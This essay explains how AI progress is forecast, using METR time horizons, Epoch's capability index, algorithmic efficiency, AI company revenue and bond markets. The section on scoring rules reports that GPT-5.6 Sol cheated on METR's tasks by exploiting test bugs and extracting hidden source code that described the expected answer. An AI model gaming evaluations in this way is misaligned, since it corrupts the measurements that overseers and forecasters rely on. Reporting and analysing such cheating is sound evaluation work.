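METR needs new timed tasks whenever models become too capable for the old ones to measure. Epoch AI instead combines benchmarks that other people have built. Most of these are informative for only a few months or years, since early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains how to join them into one long record.

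They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If an old model and a newer one are both tested on an easy benchmark, and the newer one and a third model are both tested on a hard benchmark, the newer model's results connect the old model to the third, even though those two have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to zero.

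On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available model's score has risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The rise has been fairly linear, even though the equation contains no dates.

Ho and colleagues also compared these capabilities with METR's measurements and found that a model with capability C has a time horizon of roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. A rise of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 annually, doubling it roughly every four months. Linear growth in capability thus corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The published ECI uses the same method with different units. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a rise of about five points on that scale has accompanied a doubling of the 80 percent horizon.

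Extending the trend for three more years at 0.55 units a year would bring the best model to about 4.4 units by October 2028. Ho and colleagues translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives minutes, so these appear to be weeks of 168 hours, and 17 of them would amount to more than a year of ordinary work.

A single capability score hides differences between models. Anthropic's models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts and worse on a test that uses images. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, it would be counted twice without any new evidence.

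### Projecting the time horizon

The formula for projecting a time horizon is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the horizon today, t is the time from now, and d is the doubling time. METR chose exponential growth because it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that levels off may eventually fit best. But METR had seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early part of such a curve lead to wildly different ceilings.

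Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and METR's January 2026 table lists its horizon as 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The table below shows the horizon that the formula predicts for Opus 4.6 at three doubling times. The last column shows the date on which the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours, starting from the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6.

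| Doubling time | Basis | Predicted for Opus 4.6 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR's original estimate of about seven months | 3.2 hours | April 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 6.2 hours | June 2027 |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 14.8 hours | January 2027 |

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, almost four times the prediction from the original rate. Growth from 60 minutes to 12 hours in 346 days implies a doubling time of about 97 days.

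The comparison makes the two faster rates look better than it should, because METR published them in January 2026 using models from as late as November 2025. They therefore already include much of the growth they appear to predict. In early 2025, a forecaster had the seven-month estimate and a hint in METR's data that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. A forecaster who trusted that hint would have predicted about seven hours. METR also corrected a statistical mistake between the two readings. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less.

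Even with these qualifications, the seven-month forecast was much too low. The method was sound and growth remained exponential, but the rate had changed. People who knew the data well made the same mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee recalls that the old rate implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Within about a month of making forecasts for 2026, the employee thought the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

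Errors in the starting level matter less than errors in the rate. Rearranged, the formula gives the time needed to reach a horizon H as d × log2(H/H0). If METR uses only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, close to what the 131-day rate predicted. Starting from this lower value delays the one-month horizon by about two months at the fastest rate in the table and five months at the slowest. Switching from the fastest rate to the slowest delays it by almost fifteen months.

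### Whether the rate is still changing

The ECI began to rise faster around April 2024. Ho and colleagues found this date by fitting two straight lines to the best models' scores over time and choosing the breakpoint that fit best. Scores rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the twofold increase they had required to call a change an acceleration. Their procedure also detected accelerations in 38 percent of simulated records that contained none, so the result would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because METR found that time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024.

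The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated break came several months before the first such model.

Public models since then are compatible with a steady rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted this reading but thought it defensible if one allowed for a single jump, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. His view changed when METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

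METR researchers spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

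The size of the acceleration is much less certain than the headline suggests. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The 1.4-fold figure seems more relevant to forecasts of the best model anywhere, because a company that catches up doesn't move the frontier. If horizons had been doubling every four months, a 1.4-fold acceleration would cut the doubling time to about three months, and a 1.9-fold acceleration would cut it to about two.

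Outsiders also have to take much of the finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. The researchers could share their main conclusions freely, but they acknowledge that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

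Some forecasters expect the acceleration to compound. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Suppose that one doubling of the projected horizon takes 120 days and that compounding makes each later doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings then stays below 120/(1 − 0.9), or 1,200 days, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. If each doubling takes the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite. A small and uncertain change in the rate can therefore greatly change the forecast. Compounding requires AI's help with research to grow faster than the research gets harder. METR saw no bottleneck that would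 stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check how strong that conclusion is.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Measured capability can rise because developers spend more on computation or because they learn to use it better. Algorithmic efficiency isolates the second cause by tracking how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls. This makes it a more direct measure of research progress than any benchmark score.

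Ho and colleagues estimated it with the equation

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared larger and smaller members of three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Within a generation Meta had used the same training methods and data, so the differences came from scale. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it had risen by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Keeping capability constant while b rises by that amount reduces the necessary computation by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six a year. The image recognition figures that Davidson used, 44-fold in seven years, correspond to a factor of only 1.7 a year.

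The estimate of six is very uncertain because the three generations give different values of k. The original LLaMA models imply a fivefold yearly gain, LLaMA 2 a fourfold gain, and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

If spending on computation stops growing, the central estimate implies that better algorithms alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the recent rate. Converted to time horizons, that would lengthen the doubling time from about four months to seven and a half. But the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which gives doubling times from 22 months down to four and a half, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe slowdown to almost none.

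The equation also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of computation at every scale. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this assumption. If the savings are larger for large models, some of the progress attributed to better algorithms depends on having the money to train large models. Researchers also use computation to test new ideas, so a spending freeze would probably slow algorithmic progress. The estimate of 0.3 units a year may therefore overstate progress without more computation.

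### Running out of tasks

In January 2026, one of the main researchers on the original time-horizon paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The measurements are least precise for the best models. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had people's actual times for only five of those. No task takes more than 30 hours. The confidence interval is wide even for a model well inside this range. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

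The recorded task lengths are also uncertain. METR's analysis suggests that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that look longest tend to be ones with overestimated lengths. One attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on the exact figure.

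The logistic curve can give odd results near the end of the range. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fit becomes shallower and stays above 50 percent for longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its test record was strictly better.

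*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon, which was 59 minutes at the time. The model succeeded on about 60 percent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimate was lower because it failed every task that takes two to four hours. Only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative and that the tasks were contrived.

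These criticisms are a good reason to ignore small differences between neighbouring models, but they count for less against the overall trend. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose roughly 200-fold, from under four minutes to about 12 hours, while METR's alternative curves changed the Opus 4.6 result by a factor of only about 1.5. Other tests show similar growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times between two and six months.

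The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem for measuring progress since then. By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models could do almost everything in the enlarged test. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five difficult tasks to test capability (METR, 2026).

### Scores that depend on the rules

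METR's June 2026 testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR (2026) gives three horizons for the model:

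| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 11 and 270 hours equals about 20 months of progress. None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is satisfactory. Counting them as failures can make the result too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and excluding them removes some of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

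The software around a model can matter just as much. A *harness* is the program that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* compares two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how efficiently AI learns to handle unfamiliar puzzle environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the neutral harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9 percent with a specialised harness that rival developers could not use.

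A forecaster extending a trend from earlier models' scores should use the 62.7 percent score, because the conditions are comparable. Adding the 99.9 percent score to a series of results from the neutral harness would make a change of software look like a sudden acceleration. The 99.9 percent score is better evidence of what the model can already do with suitable software.

### An audit of the evidence

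A forecaster who chooses scores carefully still has to combine them with other data. Costa (2026) set out to forecast milestones from public records but found that the records could not support the analysis. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* instead audits the records, covering 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026.

Costa wanted to relate capability to training computation, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a computation estimate and a METR time horizon. The 35 systems with published weights all had computation estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked computation estimates, including every one from 2026. The evidence is therefore missing for the models that near-term forecasts depend on most.

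Changing a test can also change the trend that forecasters extrapolate. Costa compared seven models on the old and new versions of METR's test and found that a twofold difference on the old version became about a 2.3-fold difference on the new one. When METR changed the test, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new tasks better, but part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test.

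METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73 percent. These results share tasks, methods and possible mistakes, so they provide much less confirmation than 52 independent measurements would. The percentages apply only to Costa's sample, which he selected for his planned analysis, and other researchers have yet to confirm them. Costa is still right that a forecast should specify the test version, harness and scoring rules, because a date that depends on a time horizon has no clear meaning without them.

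### From tests to research work

In November 2026, METR published a broader evaluation by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

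These weaknesses matter for forecasts of automated research because a computer can't easily check whether a research direction is good. A trend based on checkable tasks may continue for years and still be poor evidence of how well AI can choose research directions.

Data from AI companies provide a more direct comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

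Naam uses such data to argue that the famous charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates converted from the ECI to METR's scale are 33 and 41 times higher. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

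OpenAI's results look encouraging and Naam's look discouraging largely because they use different success rates. The rough estimates below come from fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each task placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

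By this calculation, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. Two points per month are very little evidence, and both lie far above the 16-minute range, but Naam's separate estimate supports the October figure. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the real progress was faster.

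Under the extrapolation formula, the level of these horizons matters less than their growth. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or less than two years at a doubling time of four months. But if reliability on real tasks grows much more slowly than success on tests, the gap widens, and no fixed correction can convert one into the other. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder once agents can do long tasks half the time could then expect it years earlier than a forecaster who requires them to succeed 80% of the time.

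## What AI revenue and financial markets imply about capability

Paying customers apply their own standards of reliability. A firm that needs an agent to succeed four times in five won't keep buying one that succeeds half the time, even if it has a long time horizon on METR's tests. Revenue therefore reflects how useful AI is across all the work customers buy it for, including work that no benchmark covers. Interest rates, share prices and spending on data centres also reflect what investors expect AI to do later.

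### Extending the revenue curve

People who prefer to extrapolate revenue argue that revenue is harder to game than a test and offers a clearer threshold for AGI. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI, but an AI industry with revenue near the size of the world economy would have to be doing a large share of the world's paid work.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project started from revenue of about $20 billion a year at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold annually. It set the target at $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. That is 5,000 times the starting figure, so the time needed is

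ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 8.52 / 1.41 ≈ 6.0 years,

which gives a date around the end of 2031. The group called the method a little silly but gave it some weight.

The forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only 1.6 years, while lowering the growth rate to twofold a year delays it until 2038. A lower threshold may well be more sensible, because AGI would probably exist for some time before its sales approached world output. Revenue also isn't directly comparable with gross domestic product (GDP), because a company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers, whereas GDP counts only the value added at each stage.

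### How the choice of months changes the date

In July 2026, Wiblin made the same kind of calculation for Anthropic alone. Over five and a half months, its revenue had grown at a rate that would multiply it 85-fold in a year. If that rate continued from May's run rate of $47 billion, Anthropic's revenue would pass world GDP in early 2028, nearly four years before the AI Futures Project's date. Wiblin called this a naive extrapolation and warned that it relied on a very short period.

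Converting five and a half months of growth to an annual rate raises it to a power of about 2.2, which magnifies any temporary influence. Anthropic's revenue surged in those months because programmers had just discovered that its coding agents worked. Growth then slowed, and according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the company's run rate was $81 billion on October 31, up from $71 billion a month earlier. If revenue had kept growing at the 85-fold annual rate, the October 31 figure would have been roughly $300 billion.

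Even when every projection starts from the October figure, the date depends heavily on which months are used to estimate growth. The earlier run rates in the first two rows below come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

| Period used to estimate Anthropic's growth | Run rate at its start | Equivalent annual growth | Date of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months to October 31 | $9 billion | 14-fold | Mid-2029 |
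| Three months to October 31 | $65 billion | 2.4-fold | End of 2034 |
| One month to October 31 | $71 billion | 4.9-fold | Spring 2031 |

Some of the instability comes from looking at one company. Anthropic grew partly by taking business from OpenAI, so You and Bye added the two companies' run rates together. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. If it tripled every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this calculation very naive, but find it useful mainly because it implies that either growth slows within six years or AI dramatically reshapes the economy.

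A forecaster can also look for when the growth rate changed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) compared a curve with a constant growth rate to one whose rate could change once, using a statistical criterion that penalises the more complicated curve. It estimated that OpenAI's revenue grew 3.2-fold a year, from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. This kind of test makes the choice of period less arbitrary, but it can detect a change only after it has happened.

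### What the accounts add

Most run rates come from company announcements or anonymous sources. Anthropic's S-1, the registration document that a company files before selling shares to the American public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at its accounts in October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists the revenue:

| Period | Revenue | Compared with a year earlier |
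|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Not given |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4-fold |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | 11.9-fold |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | 14-fold |

These figures confirm that the growth was real and sped up until the middle of 2026. A run rate can also differ greatly from a year's sales. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion during 2025 but ended the year with a run rate of $9 billion, because most of the growth came late in the year.

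The S-1 also reported an $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Financial Express explains that $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose. The loss from operations was $693 million, about 4 percent of revenue. The net loss therefore does little to suggest that Anthropic was attracting customers by selling far below cost, which would have made their payments poor evidence of usefulness.

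Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, vary widely, and analysts disagree about which costs to include. Wiblin cites a rise from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the year to May 2026, while the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) inferred about 44 percent for the second quarter from data on computing. By either estimate, customers paid well above what it cost to serve them.

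Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, after growing more than 140 percent in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) offers explanations for the slowdown, including users' dislike of several Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and possibly a seasonal dip. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's revenue could have mistaken a loss of market share for a slowdown in AI.

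Reports of OpenAI's revenue run rate conflict. On September 29, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure close to $70 billion. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier.

The quarterly revenue fits the lower figure better. A run rate of $70 billion in September would require $5.8 billion of sales that month. Revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, which would leave $4.2 billion for July and August, a run rate of $25 billion. But OpenAI's reported run rate in August was already over $40 billion. The $70 billion figure may include signed contracts that had not yet produced sales.

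If OpenAI was also at about $50 billion at the end of October, the two companies had a combined run rate of $131 billion, which had grown since August at an annual rate of about 2.4-fold, much more slowly than in the first half of 2026. Adding the two figures is imprecise, as You and Bye point out, because OpenAI counts only the share it receives when a customer buys through a cloud provider, while Anthropic counts the full price. This difference distorts the combined total more than its growth rate, unless the proportion of cloud sales changes.

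### Why growth might slow

After the December 2025 forecast, a reader asked the AI Futures Project why it trusted its capability model more than revenue. One of the model's authors replied by asking which company's revenue to extrapolate, since OpenAI's and the chip maker Nvidia's would give different dates.

The author's main objection was to the assumption of constant growth. Young companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, and none has grown to the size of the world economy. A forecaster who relied only on the record of past companies would conclude that AGI never arrives. To argue that AI companies will be an exception, the forecaster has to make a claim about what AI will be able to do, and might as well extrapolate capability directly.

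Another participant agreed that revenue growth normally slows, but argued that this is why it would be informative if it did not. Most companies find one successful product and do not keep dramatically improving their range. If AI companies were still more than doubling their revenue every year at around $100 billion, it would suggest either that existing models had more economic potential than people realised, or that developers were making real progress toward transformative AI.

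This second use of revenue is more convincing than extending a line. It requires a record of how fast large companies normally grow, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* provides. It found four American companies in the past fifty years that had gone from less than $1 billion in annual revenue to more than $10 billion within three years: Moderna, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google.

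Only seven US companies had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in less than a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and the median company of the seven grew 1.3-fold a year. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did it in five years. The list may have gaps because the author had no complete database and relied largely on language models to find candidates, checking some of the results by hand.

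If AI revenue grew 1.3-fold a year from $131 billion, in line with the reference class of large companies, it would reach $100 trillion in early 2052. If it grew 4.1-fold a year, in line with the AI companies' own trend, it would reach that level in mid-2031. Both projections use market evidence, but they are about twenty years apart.

Anthropic has already grown faster than the past companies in its reference class. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. The past cases still show how such growth can end. Gilead Sciences more than doubled its revenue in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere doubled its revenue in 2022 when gas prices rose. Both companies' revenues levelled off and declined over the next two years. When Epoch AI made the comparison, OpenAI was also planning for slower growth. It projected that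 its revenue would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, twofold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may consist of several S-shaped curves, each of which starts when models become good enough for a new kind of work. ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced the first large one. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew more than tenfold to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents may have started another curve in late 2025. Whether growth picks up again would then depend on how many kinds of work models have yet to become good enough for, such as large projects or office work outside programming. Forecasters cannot tell when models will be ready for the next kind of work by fitting a smooth line to total revenue.

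### Revenue when models do not improve

Revenue can rise for years without any new capability. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing models. They also think that if the two companies' revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capabilities then stopped improving, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

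Computing capacity also affects revenue. Wiblin says the world's available AI computing power triples every year. If the capacity used to serve customers also tripled and revenue per unit of capacity stayed the same, an AI company's revenue would triple even if its models didn't change. Better models, higher prices and everything else would then account for only a factor of about 1.4 in the 4.1-fold growth that the AI Futures Project calculates.

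Prices help to show whether demand or supply is driving sales growth. H100 rental prices rose in early 2026 while the supply of computing power was expanding rapidly, so demand must have grown even faster. Rising prices and sales together are better evidence than rising sales alone that AI has become more useful, although some of the extra demand may have come from people discovering what older models could do.

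Limited supply can also hide an improvement in AI capability. A company whose chips are all busy can serve new customers only by raising prices or turning others away, however good its latest model is. Wiblin reports that the number of machines able to print the most advanced chips is growing by only 20 percent a year. If that limits computing power later in the decade, revenue growth could slow while models in the laboratory continue to improve.

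Competition has a similar effect, because rivals with equally good models cut prices and customers keep more of the benefit. Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic spent an additional $5 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its revenue per dollar of computing capacity fell. If several companies could supply AGI cheaply, it might bring in much less revenue than the wages of the workers it replaced, so the clear threshold sought by those who favor revenue as a measure might never appear.

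To predict from revenue when AI will reach a capability, a forecaster needs an estimate of how revenue and capability move together. The AI Futures Project, for example, has fitted a relationship between revenue and the ECI. The forecaster has to revise any such estimate when prices or profit margins change.

### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates depend partly on how much wealth people expect to have in the future. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used these rates to work out whether investors expected transformative AI. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the theory that market prices reflect the information available to investors.

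People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Both push up the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. Economists often write the relationship as

r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer to have something now rather than later, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone became certain that growth would be 10 percent, the rate would rise to 11 percent.

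A risk of extinction should also raise the rate. People who may not live to collect their savings have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. In the equation, a 5 percent chance of extinction each year adds about five percentage points to ρ. Interest rates therefore have an advantage over the share prices of AI companies, which rapid growth might raise and extinction would make worthless.

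Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

There is also a less dramatic possibility, which is that investors consider an early economic boom possible but unlikely. The simple equation assumes that people know what growth will be. Suppose instead that there is some chance of a boom starting in ten years and raising growth from 2 percent to 10 percent for the following twenty. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1 as before, the real yield on a 30-year bond would be:

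| Chance of the boom | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A one-in-five chance of a boom has little effect on the bond's yield because the bond keeps its full value if the boom never happens. Even if the boom brought unlimited growth, a 20 percent chance of it would raise the yield by at most about three quarters of a percentage point. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move yields by that much. Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence against a confident consensus that a boom is coming, but weak evidence against a smaller chance of one.

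The argument is also about economic growth rather than capability. An Automated Coder could exist in 2028 without raising consumption much for several years. An investor who expected this would have little reason to demand a higher yield on a 30-year bond.

### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Some economists doubt that faster growth would raise rates as the equation predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth, such as whether people get more of what they already buy or can buy things that did not exist before. Someone who expects to own ten cars has little reason to save for an eleventh, but someone who expects AI to develop a costly treatment that adds decades to life has a strong reason to save for it, and that saving would push interest rates down.

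Expectations about who will own the AI matter too. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and their income goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the automated labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. They accept a lower productive return on capital because owning it also gives them a larger share of that labour.

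If shares of AI labour are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without competition for those shares. If Maresca is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. The result depends on people believing that wealth will determine who controls AI labour, and acting on that belief years in advance.

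In an online discussion, one reader questioned the extinction half of the argument, doubting that people who expect disaster borrow and spend. They may plan for the futures in which they survive, since their plans matter only in those. They would then save about as much as they do now, and interest rates would barely reflect the danger.

### Bond yields around model releases

Two economists at MIT measured how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, looking for changes in expectations instead of judging the overall level of interest rates. If a new model leads investors to expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, long-term yields should rise after its release.

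Yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. The changes were large and statistically significant, mostly in long-term bonds. Because inflation-protected yields fell too, lower expected inflation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In a simple version of the theory above, the fall means investors either lowered their expectations for consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, had become less likely. This is odd if each release showed AI becoming more capable. It makes more sense if investors had expected even better models, since a release changes prices only to the extent that it surprises people.

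The result is limited evidence against the claim that bond investors ignore AI. Those two years had few major releases, and inflation reports and central bank decisions were also moving yields. The longer yields stay low after a release, the more likely it is that other news was responsible.

### Whether investors could be wrong

Investors may not know enough about AI for bond prices to be informative. In 2023, few people both understood AI research and managed large bond portfolios. This concern was weaker by late 2026, because Anthropic had completed the largest share offering on record, and its S-1 described a business plan built on AI that improves itself.

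An informed investor might also be unable to profit from the belief. Someone who expects interest rates to rise can borrow long-term bonds, sell them, and hope to buy them back more cheaply. Until then, the investor has to pay the interest on the borrowed bonds and cover any losses, possibly for years. If prices correct only when transformative AI arrives, the investor profits when money is of least use, because everyone is either rich or dead.

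Someone who has to hold the position until AGI does face this difficulty, but a professional trader could make money much sooner if other investors came to share the belief within a year or two. Difficulty in trading could therefore explain why interest rates rise late more easily than it could explain why investors would ignore, for thirty years, something that many of them expect.

Bond yields were rising in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Yields on ordinary bonds rise with expected inflation, and companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push up interest rates whether or not those data centres turn out to be worth the money. The rise in yields is therefore not enough on its own to show that investors had begun to expect AGI.

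### Share prices

Anthropic's share price provides a more specific but unsteady forecast. In early October 2026, investors were discussing a valuation of about $2 trillion. It fell to roughly $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold shares in November at $83, which again valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and that trading opened at $111.50 the next day. The valuation's fall of about a quarter and its recovery within six weeks did not reflect similar changes in what AI systems could do.

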